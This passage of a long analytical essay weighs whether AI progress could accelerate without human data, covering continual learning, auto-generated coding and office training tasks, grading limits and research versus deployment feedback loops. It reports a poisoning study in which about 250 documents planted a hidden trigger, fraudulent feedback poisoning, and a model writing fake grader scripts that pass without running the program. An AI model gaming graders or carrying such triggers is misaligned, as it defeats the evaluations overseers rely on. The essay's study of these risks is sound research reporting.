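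The leading general models still improve mainly through new releases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists the newest models in November 2026 as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. A new version isn't always better at everything a user cares about. By early December, Mowshowitz had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 (*AI #197*).

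Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would probably be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. By early December, no leading laboratory appeared to have released a general assistant that learns each user's job by updating its weights. A generous reader could count dreaming and longer contexts as partial success, since Douglas didn't say that the solution had to work like a person's memory. The forecast looks wrong by Patel's standard, which is that an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human would. It is too early to judge the even odds that Patel gave for 2032 or those that the *AI 2027* author gave for the end of 2028.

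Patel now has a specific idea of how on-the-job learning might work by the end of 2027, which he describes in his August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. An AI would work alongside someone for a week, the person would give it a thumbs up or down, and the developer would distil the successful weeks into the main model. Each round of learning would make the model competent enough for slightly different work, from which it could learn more. A single rating would determine which weeks the model learns from, and Cursor's experience suggests that this would be easy to game.

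### Combining what thousands of copies learn

Even if one copy could learn its firm's ways perfectly, that wouldn't guarantee a way to combine the lessons of thousands of copies in one model, which Patel's explosion would still require.

Many lessons conflict. One firm wants its assistant to record the cleaning cost before the bill arrives. Another wants the opposite because it records costs only when it pays them. A model trained on both corrections without knowing the reasons for them might do the wrong thing half the time at each firm. It has to learn when each rule applies, which users rarely explain. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in learning from conversations. A single reply from a user may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may not justify any lasting change. For example, a finance director who snaps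 at the assistant during the annual audit might not want it to behave differently once the audit is over.

One solution is to keep the lessons separate. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared network that processes a user's interactions, keeps a compact description of that user and produces a small set of additional weights for the main model. The network updates the description as new interactions arrive without reprocessing the old ones, so the computation per update doesn't grow with the length of the history. This suits personal preferences, and the firms with opposite accounting rules would each get their own version. But the shared model would learn nothing from either firm, so this approach loses the pooling of lessons that Patel's argument depends on.

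Privacy concerns support the same conclusion. Models can memorise their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Removing names from a firm's records would not be enough, because what a model learns from them may itself be confidential. For example, an assistant might learn that one of the firm's steel suppliers always accepts 8% less in the last week of a quarter, which competitors could use. Even if a laboratory could combine such lessons safely, firms might not agree to share them.

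Feedback may also be dishonest. If users' approval changes a shared model, a fraudster could open hundreds of accounts and use them to approve whenever the assistant accepts invoices with altered bank details. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion weights. The documents were in the pre-training data, and the trigger only made the model produce nonsense, so the result is indirect evidence about user feedback. But it suggests that a laboratory can't rely on honest data to outweigh a small amount of bad data.

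A laboratory could protect itself by accepting only lessons that many unconnected firms confirm. That would make poisoning harder, reveal fewer secrets and filter out most rules that apply at only one firm. General skills, such as how to chase a late invoice politely, would probably still be accepted. But a laboratory could more easily buy or simulate lessons that thousands of firms can confirm, and it would miss most of the knowledge that exists in only a few workplaces. Pooled experience could still be very valuable, but with these protections it would amount to much less than the 200 working years a week that 10,000 copies could gain in theory.

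## Whether AI researchers could build their own training tasks

An AI company that can't pool lessons from thousands of workplaces needs another source of practice for its models. Most of the tasks it can buy cost $200–$2,000 each, largely because people design and check them, so the obvious way to get more is to have AI models build them. Models already build programming tasks on a large scale, and developers have started using them to build tasks for office work. If AI systems that do research could build good tasks for every skill they lack, the company could keep improving its models without deploying them in workplaces.

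### Turning public code into tasks

Programmers keep much of the world's open-source software on GitHub, where they usually submit bug fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. A pull request often comes with a written report of the bug and tests that show whether the bug is gone. In a training task, the report can serve as the instruction, the code change as the reference solution and the tests as the grader. The task still lacks an environment, which is a copy of the program that runs as it did before the fix, with the right versions of all the other software it needs.

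*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a system that builds training tasks from pull requests. It first selects pull requests using simple rules. The project must be in Python and have at least five stars (a rough sign that other people use it), and the change must link to a bug report and affect more than the tests. One AI agent then reads the project's documentation to find out how to install and test it, and another writes the installation recipe. A third fills gaps in the programmer's tests and writes a script that runs the relevant ones.

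The system builds the program and runs the script once on the code with the bug, where it has to fail, and once on the code with the fix, where it has to pass. A fourth agent checks the results for signs of cheating, such as a script that always reports success, and sends any error back to the agent that made it. The system processed about 572,000 pull requests on 64 machines and produced 45,320 working environments in about two weeks. The environments cost $891,000 to build, or about $20 each.

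Many of them were poor training tasks. In one, the bug report specifies a check of a full identifier, but the test uses only the first seven characters, so the task can't be solved as written. In another, the report gives the file and the exact text to change, so there is nothing to work out. To find tasks of a useful difficulty, Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, attempt each task four times. They kept its successful attempts at the tasks it solved once or twice. This cost another $576,000 and left about 13,000 attempts at roughly 9,000 tasks. The total cost came to about $163 per task kept, a little less than the price of the cheapest tasks that laboratories usually buy.

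Alibaba's version is much larger and covers many programming languages. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, narrowed them to about a million, and ended with 807,693 environments. A single agent builds each environment and can test its own script by switching the program between its broken and fixed states. Letting the agent retry in this way raised its success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a set of test cases.

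The agent can also cheat. A script that searches the source file for the words of the fix will fail before the fix and pass after it, without running the program. Alibaba therefore has a model inspect every script for such tricks. In a trial with 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that failed before the fix and passed after it in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection. About one in twelve of its apparent successes was a fake, so models can do something like reward hacking when they write graders, not only when they are graded. Chen and colleagues also found vague instructions and tests that didn't match the instructions. The model they trained to spot such faults agreed with human judgements 78.7% of the time.

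New features are harder to turn into tasks than bugs. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project that built environments for about 49% of 3,900 pull requests. After a preliminary check, the team attributed the failures to changes that added features. A test for a feature has to establish that it does what it should, while a test for a bug often needs to show only that the error has stopped.

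### What models gained

Training on these tasks helps with programming. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to imitate the attempts they had kept. The version with 32 billion weights then solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench, the earlier collection of about 21,000 tasks. The gain was much smaller for the version with 72 billion weights, which solved 66.0%, compared with 63.4% after training on SWE-rebench.

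The larger model's score on a mathematics test also rose from 60.4% to 72.6%, although the training contained no mathematics exercises. Its general knowledge barely changed. The gain looks like useful transfer, but some of it may come from copying how GLM-4.7 reasons through a problem, since both versions started as raw pre-trained models and learned from this stronger model. Other demonstrations might have taught that way of reasoning equally well.

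Alibaba's team also tried RL, which raised the score of a model with 30 billion weights from about 32% to 42.0% on a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages. In a separate experiment, another model trained to imitate 500,000 successful attempts improved from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would reject a good deal of the code that passes SWE-bench's tests, so the gains in usable code may be smaller.

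The models did the tedious part of making these tasks, but people had found the bugs and written the fixes. If each of Alibaba's 807,693 tasks took a person a full working day, they would add up to about 740 years of continuous work, less than a tenth of the 10,000 years in Mechanize's estimate. Alibaba had already converted about three-quarters of the suitable pull requests from five years of GitHub's history. It can relax its rules to find more, but would struggle to find ten times as many of the same quality.

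### Models that set their own problems

A model that invents problems doesn't depend on this stock of human fixes. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. In the first, it explores a working program, adds a bug, and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. In the second, it sees the tests removed in the first role and has to repair the program until they pass. Software checks that the bug breaks something and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

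Both roles learn by RL. The repairer scores 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the planter's reward is:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1

The planter earns 0.775 for a bug that the repairer fixes in 1 of 8 attempts, and −0.575 for one that it fixes in 7 of 8. The planter therefore earns the most from bugs that the repairer can fix only occasionally.

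The model, with 32 billion weights, gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy that practised in the same programs on bug reports and tests written by people. This is strong evidence that problems a model creates for itself can replace human-written ones in programming, at least for a model of this size.

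The model was not a good judge of what makes a problem worthwhile, though, and people still had to supply the important ideas about what to practise. When Wei and colleagues just told it to plant bugs, it made trivial changes to single lines, such as turning a 0 into a 1. It learned more after they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements. The reward for difficulty, which was supposed to teach it to set better problems, worked barely better than a reward for any valid bug.

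The method also needs real programs to damage. Some researchers have tried self-play with almost no outside data, but Wei and colleagues doubt that a model can learn more this way than the rules of its environment and what it already knows. They argue that a person with only an interpreter for the programming language Python could master every detail of the language but would never discover the much larger body of knowledge in the software people have built with it.

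### Generated offices

Developers have no public collection of office work that they can break to make training tasks, so they have models create simulated offices. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that lists what users of an application would want to do, designs a database and tools to fit, and then writes the code. If the application doesn't start properly, a model summarises the error and the system tries again. The average application has about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools.

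*Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers generate simulated computers, complete with folders and files. They expand a short description of a person into a detailed life at work, such as that of a senior financial adviser in Denver with a manager, a junior colleague and three new wealthy clients. A model plans her folders and then writes the files in order, so that a spreadsheet from July builds on the one from February. One agent sets about a month's work for her, and another does it and can consult simulated colleagues.

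Ge and colleagues made 1,000 such computers. Each simulation took an agent over 8 hours and more than 2,000 turns, and they report that lessons from the simulations significantly improved agents' performance on both similar and different office tasks. If each computer holds about a month of work, as estimated, the set contains about 83 working years. Matching Mechanize's 10,000 continuous years, or 44,000 working years, would take about 530,000 computers. Making 64 attempts at each would take about 31,000 agents running for a year, which a large laboratory could probably afford. But nobody tested the estimate of a month by doing the work, and an invented adviser's files contain only what a model has already learned, correctly or not, about financial advice.

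Some evidence also suggests that invented business tasks teach general skills. *AgentMercury* (Jeong, 2026) reports training models by RL in 4,783 generated environments covering 14 industries and 50 countries. The models' scores rose on tests of business work, and also on tests of reasoning, coding and scientific computing, which the environments did not target. This is the kind of transfer Mechanize's founders hope for, although none of the tests was a real job.

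### Whether cheap tasks are good enough

Erdil and the other founders of Mechanize have argued that generated tasks are a false economy. With the computing cost for each task heading towards $2,400, they compared saving money on the task itself to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected laboratories to move from generated tasks to ones that experts spend a long time on.

The argument holds only if cheap tasks are bad. OpenSWE's tasks were bad on average, but filtering fixed much of that, and even with the filtering, each remaining task cost far less than $2,400. A laboratory can therefore sometimes get good tasks by spending money on computing instead of experts' time.

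However, OpenSWE's filter has the serious weakness of throwing out every task that a model always fails, whether the task is broken or is the sort of hard problem that a leading laboratory wants. The filter works well for finding tasks near a model's present level but poorly for finding out what the model can't yet do, which is what Mechanize charges for.

Mechanize also relies on AI to build its tasks. It tells applicants that its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents, because writing code by hand is now too slow. An engineer still spends a week on each task, mostly making the grader fair. For example, a task might ask a model to upload its work to the main branch of a project. If the model uploads it to its own copy of the project and the grader checks only the original, good work scores zero. An engineer has to read many attempts to tell this kind of failure from a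 lack of ability. The company has automated parts of the process and expects to automate more, but it expects future tasks to need whole teams.

Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, another company that builds RL environments, says the supply of experts is the main limit. He gave Transformer the example of tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Building these tasks requires people who are very good at such attacks, and there are "only so many" to hire. Companies that try to go too fast, he said, will "just produce slop". He accepts that this could change. Prompt injection may be one of the first areas where it does, because software can often check whether an attack worked, and a model could practise attacking and defending as Wei's model practised planting and repairing bugs. McIntyre and Mechanize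 both sell expert-built tasks, so they have a commercial reason to doubt that AI could build them, but they also see more failed tasks than almost anyone else.

### Grading what one does not understand

Reed doubts that a sealed laboratory can check its own progress, even with automated researchers, because they couldn't evaluate success at tasks they don't yet understand. He asks how one version of Claude would know, from only the score on a test of becoming president of the United States, that its latest algorithm had made the next version better at becoming president.

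Programming largely avoids this problem because the right answer comes from outside the model. In OpenSWE it comes from the programmer who fixed the bug, and in self-play it is the program as it was before the model broke it. The grader can therefore correctly judge a repair that the model cannot make. Davidson relies on the same asymmetry in the Forethought essay, arguing that it is easier to construct a hard problem and check an answer than to solve it.

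Tests are much less useful when the same model also writes the questions and answers. The system in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites all three together and keeps a task only if the answer passes the tests. This catches contradictions between them but not a mistake that all three share. The system produces command-line tasks, where running the program exposes many errors. But if a model used the same method to write a tax exercise and got the limit on a deduction wrong, the question, answer and tests would all contain the wrong limit, and training would reinforce it.

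More careful grading helps, but it can miss a mistake that every attempt shares. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of its two newest models, 12.7% of it on grading. The graders compare attempts with one another, so they can pick the best of several solutions that pass the tests. The model's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Graders comparing tax returns could likewise pick out a clear one, but if every return uses the wrong limit, the winner will too. Transformer describes the sceptics' view as a catch-22, in which models need data from messy real settings before they can understand those settings well enough to generate such data.

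For the same reason, Reed doubts that a laboratory could invent continual learning by itself. He points out that evolution had a varied set of real problems to work with. Without such a set, automated researchers might pick the method that suits their artificial tests.

Davidson has a good answer to Reed's objection when the job is AI research. The laboratory has complete access to that work, so it can watch its own systems fail at real research and build tasks around those failures. Some of the results can also be graded without relying on anyone's judgment, by measuring whether a new training method lowers a model's error. But it may take months to find out whether a whole line of research was worth pursuing, and no quick test can show this sooner. Reed's objection is therefore weak for running experiments, stronger for choosing them, and strongest for work outside the laboratory.

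### Davidson's three shortages

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems inside a laboratory improve AI software, and AI progress accelerates rapidly with little growth in hardware. In a September 2026 Forethought essay, Davidson examined whether a lack of data could prevent this. He distinguished shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage, a classification he credited to Herbie Bradley.

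Quantity means more examples like those a company already has. Davidson doesn't expect a shortage of these to matter. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate past improvements in software, which consist of getting the same ability from less computing and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

Quality means better examples of skills the data already shows. Davidson describes a rough "human-quality ceiling", the standard of the best data a company can easily get from experts or from things people have made. A company can improve its data up to that ceiling by removing the worst of it or hiring better experts. To go further, AI has to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about each step for a long time and then training on the result. Davidson thinks this is possible but harder. OpenSWE and SWE-Universe work below the ceiling,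 since every task comes with a human fix. Wei's self-play mostly does too, because people wrote the program the model has to restore.

New inventions can create gaps in coverage, the range of skills that appear in the data. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, models will have only those researchers' notes to learn from, and models that learn inefficiently may be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. A company can overcome it by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by making models learn more efficiently, but both take time and computing power. The disadvantage disappears once models learn new ideas as readily as people do.

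Davidson concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, and says he would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. But Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at coming up with new paradigms.

### Whether progress would still accelerate

Davidson's main argument is that losing human data makes every later step harder by about the same amount. A simple series shows what follows from this. Suppose AI improves in equal steps that take 12 months, then 8, then about 5.3, with each taking two-thirds as long as the last. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds:

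12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

If the shortages make each step 50% longer, the steps take 18 months, then 12, then 8, and the limit rises to 54 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates.

The result changes if the handicap grows. Say it multiplies the length of the first step by 1.5, and the multiplier itself grows by a factor g at each later step. Then the total is:

18 / (1 − 2g/3) months, if g is less than 1.5

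| Growth of the handicap per step | First three steps (months) | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1) | 18, 12, 8 | 54 months |
| 20% (g = 1.2) | 18, 14.4, 11.5 | 90 months |
| 50% (g = 1.5) | 18, 18, 18 | None |

If the handicap in this example grows by 50% per step, the acceleration disappears. Davidson's other prediction would fail with much smaller growth. The total stays within twice the original 36 months only if the handicap grows by no more than 12.5% per step.

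One argument for a constant handicap is that a company can lose its supply of superior human examples only once, and the paradigm tax should shrink as models learn more efficiently. Davidson adds that in many areas data has already been getting close to the human ceiling, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect must be small. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he considers how reaching the ceiling could help. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, recent progress already includes that drag, and the drag would stop growing afterwards. He thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely. Wei's experiment also supports a constant handicap, because the model learned more when it kept producing new bugs as it improved than when it practised on bugs from an earlier run.

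Other evidence suggests that costs will rise. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. Fu and colleagues found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal gain required a larger increase in training than the last. Mechanize expects to need teams where one engineer is now enough. Graders can also become less reliable as the work they assess improves, as the Center for AI Safety found when its automated judge scored newer agents. But some of these costs were already rising while AI improved quickly, so forecasts based on past progress may include them.

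Computing is probably the weakest point in Davidson's argument. He concedes that if many software advances work only at larger scales, a fixed supply of computing could plausibly block an explosion, but he treats this as separate from the problem of data. The two problems are hard to separate because companies increasingly use computing to make good data. 39% of OpenSWE's budget went to attempts at tasks and to selecting the useful ones, and beyond the level of human ability, AI would have to use scarce computing to produce every demonstration. If each step required more computing than the last, the handicap from running out of human examples would keep growing, even though they ran out only once.

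The handicap seems more likely to stay roughly constant for programming and for experiments that a computer can score, so data shortages alone probably wouldn't stop progress there from accelerating. For skills such as choosing what to research, the evidence weakly favours a growing handicap, and Davidson's limit of twice as long looks much less secure than his claim about acceleration. Nobody has published an estimate of g. A laboratory could make one by recording, for each new generation of models, how much expert time and computing it takes to produce a fair task that the latest model usually fails.

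## One laboratory's research or the whole economy's feedback

AI can speed up its own progress through two feedback loops. In the research loop, a better model does better AI research, which produces an even better model. In the deployment loop, a better model attracts more users, and their work yields data for training an even better one. Davidson's forecast depends mainly on the research loop, while Reed and Patel put more weight on the deployment loop.

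### What each loop needs from outside

The research loop needs chips, electricity and money from outside the laboratory. The laboratory already employs the people who do the parts of research that models can't yet do. The loop doesn't need workers in other occupations to demonstrate their jobs, such as an accountant showing how she closes the books. A laboratory with no customers could in principle run this loop for years if investors kept paying.

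The deployment loop depends on thousands of other organisations giving agents real work, letting the developer keep the records, and reporting whether the work turned out well. If a firm uses an agent for its monthly accounts but forbids training on the records, the developer earns revenue but gets no training data.

Revenue connects the two loops. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing and generates more data. Output can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. They note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although outside investment still covers most of the companies' spending. The research loop may therefore come to need money from other firms, even if it never needs their data.

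### A workplace the laboratory already owns

AI research is a special case because the laboratory is also the workplace, so it can study every failure. If an agent posts a wrong entry in a customer's ledger, the developer may never hear about it.

The laboratory's own records are also plentiful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that software checked every action before it ran. At that rate, the agents would record 30,000 years of continuous work in one year, three times the volume of practice in Mechanize's estimate. Anthropic can study these records without a customer's permission, although most are probably repetitive and an hour of an agent's work may contain much less than an hour of a person's.

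Laboratories have other reasons to automate research early. AI researchers are expensive to employ, a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and nobody needs a licence to run one.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, nevertheless expect AI to automate most other jobs before research, or at about the same time. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they wrote that reasoning is only part of a researcher's job, which also requires acting independently, working with other people, using complicated software and keeping a long project on course. An AI system that could do all this could also do most office jobs, so automation would spread widely before AI took over research completely.

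Their worked example is the medical scientist. They judged that only 6 of the job's 14 tasks in a US occupational survey, and only 1 of the 5 most important, needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence about AI research, because several of the other tasks involve things like toxic materials and tissue samples. Their points about independence and long-term coherence do apply to AI research.

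That part depends on how well skills transfer between jobs. If a model that learns to manage a six-month research project can then manage an accounts department, Erdil and Barnett are right that the two jobs would be automated at about the same time. But if RL mostly teaches narrow skills, as they have argued about current models, a laboratory could give its models huge amounts of practice at AI research and automate that job before accounting. Poor transfer would make the whole economy harder to automate and make it more likely that AI research would be automated first.

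They also expect AI companies to earn more from ordinary work than from research and development, because the US spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research and development labour. This is a good reason to expect wide deployment once models are capable enough, but a laboratory might still prioritise its own research if it believed that doing so would put it ahead of every competitor.

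### How much AI research models do now

Anthropic has published the most specific figures. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

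Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal documents. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, and with Claude it now takes none. If everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with the rest presumably adds to this, but other steps can then limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's staff now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

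When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said in its safety assessment that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that it had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The share of work that Claude leads can therefore rise quickly while the speed of progress changes much less.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Asking staff how much AI helps them is not very reliable either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report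 by Anthropic, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have, which could eventually provide a better check.

### Two complete research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole projects. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

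The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the two papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agents could use an AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts in fifteen rounds of revision. They mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

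Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. It is also unclear how much progress at leading laboratories requires this kind of open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from raising a known score, which agents do well. Nathan Lambert argued in a 2025 Interconnects essay that the open-ended research matters most. He described researchers looking through data, developing intuitions and starting large training runs on a hunch. His example was a small set of instruction-following data that unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics, which he called a lucky find.

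The agents' failures give Erdil and Barnett some support. An agent that ignores instructions, misjudges its time and sticks with a failing plan would also be bad at running an accounts department. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* had similar trouble with expense claims and other office work.

However, the experiment shows why a laboratory may fix these problems in research first. The agents' logs record every mistake, so developers could build training tasks around the moments when an agent gave up on a good idea too early. They might also use AI reviewers as graders, since the reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. But because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

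### Whether the research loop is strong enough

Even if models do more of the research, progress won't necessarily accelerate, because each further improvement may be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in human staff or in computing for training. In their model, this happens if:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which they calculate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimate that both triple each year, so r is about 1. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An increase in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points, which is c. The last term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one point better.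 The condition becomes:

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

A one-point improvement, such as that from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), less than the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

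The result is sensitive to the inputs, though. They also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only triple, r rises to about 2.1:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | r × e × c if efficiency triples each year | r × e × c if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

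With the highest estimates of both, progress would already be accelerating by itself. The top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey is twofold, which is too low in both columns. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

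An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think e is probably rising. Their calculation suggests that the research loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself over this period, but it is weak evidence that the loop will stay below that level over the next year or two.

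Computing for experiments could still hold the loop back. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. (This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either eventually limits output.) If the same figure applied to researchers and experiments, and the two started out equally important, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing for experiments would increase research output by at most:

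(1/2)^(0.7/(0.7 − 1)) ≈ 5 times

A fivefold increase would still matter a lot, but it would not be an explosion. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity for AI research, and if it is 1 or more, the limit does not apply.

The research loop could also accelerate without making models much better at other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones the economy uses. Their condition for acceleration in algorithms includes only the narrow ones, so a laboratory could make its training far more efficient while its models barely improved at bookkeeping. They consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, which is close to what Reed expects from a sealed laboratory. But they add that a narrow system might discover a highly sample-efficient way of learning, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.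 Davidson's forecast relies on something like this.

### How much deployment contributes so far

Cunningham and colleagues' model has a similar condition for the deployment loop. If computing stays fixed and only data grows, the effect of data on capability, multiplied by the effect of capability on use, has to exceed 1. Suppose that 10% more data makes models 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability brings in 3% more work. The product is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, so the stock of data would keep growing, but its percentage growth rate would fall. The real values are unknown, partly because laboratories publish little about their data.

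Evidence from firms suggests that this loop is still weak in most occupations. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about 90% of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Firms can use AI without noticing any effect, so these answers don't measure adoption, but they do suggest that few firms had given agents a large share of their work, which the deployment loop needs.

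AI's current work is also concentrated in a few fields. In an update to its September 2025 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that use was still concentrated in certain tasks, mostly related to coding. Deployment is therefore providing the most new experience in programming, where developers need it least because the field already has the most public data and the best automatic graders.

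### Research first, then every other job

In his Forethought essay, Davidson puts the loops in sequence. Developers first keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research, which he defines as a company making about as much progress with only its AI systems as it would with only its human researchers. The software intelligence explosion follows, and AI learns thousands of other jobs only after that, from data about each one.

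He suggests several ways the explosion could produce a learner at least as sample-efficient as a person. Researchers might find better training algorithms or an entirely new approach to AI. Models might learn much more within a session, especially if they could keep their working notes as internal numerical states instead of words. Or they might generate useful practice from a small amount of real data. He isn't sure that better training algorithms alone would be enough, but he expects some combination of these to work.

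The remaining problem is data about each job, and Davidson has a simple sum for it. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce:

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years of experience

He rounds this to 300 working years, which would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, who might need three years to become good at a job. Covering 1,000 occupations would require recording a million people and would produce about 300,000 working years, nearly seven times Mechanize's 44,000. Davidson presents this as what could happen if the whole world cooperated. He expects AI to learn skills specific to one role more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job. His guess that AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion applies only to competitive industries, where one firm's adoption would pressure the others.

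The sum counts total hours, not how long each recording lasts. After four months, no recording would cover a full year of anyone's work. A thousand accountants would provide about 4,000 monthly closes, but none of the recordings would follow an error from January to the audit the next winter. Old emails and accounts could fill some of these gaps, but recording more people at once doesn't help much with jobs whose important results take years to appear.

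### How fast ordinary use would supply the data

Davidson's calculation assumes an organised effort to record people, but the deployment loop would have to collect its data from whatever work firms gave to agents anyway. A hypothetical example shows how long this could take.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, spread evenly across firms. 20% of the firms adopt an AI agent, which does 10% of the hours there, and 5% of the resulting records are usable for training. The usable experience each year is:

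100,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 100 work-years

At that rate, collecting 300 work-years would take three years. If half of the records were usable, they would supply 1,000 work-years a year, and collecting 300 would take less than four months. The 300 comes from Davidson's sum, but the number of workers and all the percentages are invented.

| Change to the example | Usable work-years per year | Time to reach 300 |
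|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 3 years |
| 50% of records usable | 1,000 | Under 4 months |
| 50% of firms adopt | 250 | About 14 months |
| 5,000 workers in the occupation | 5 | 60 years |

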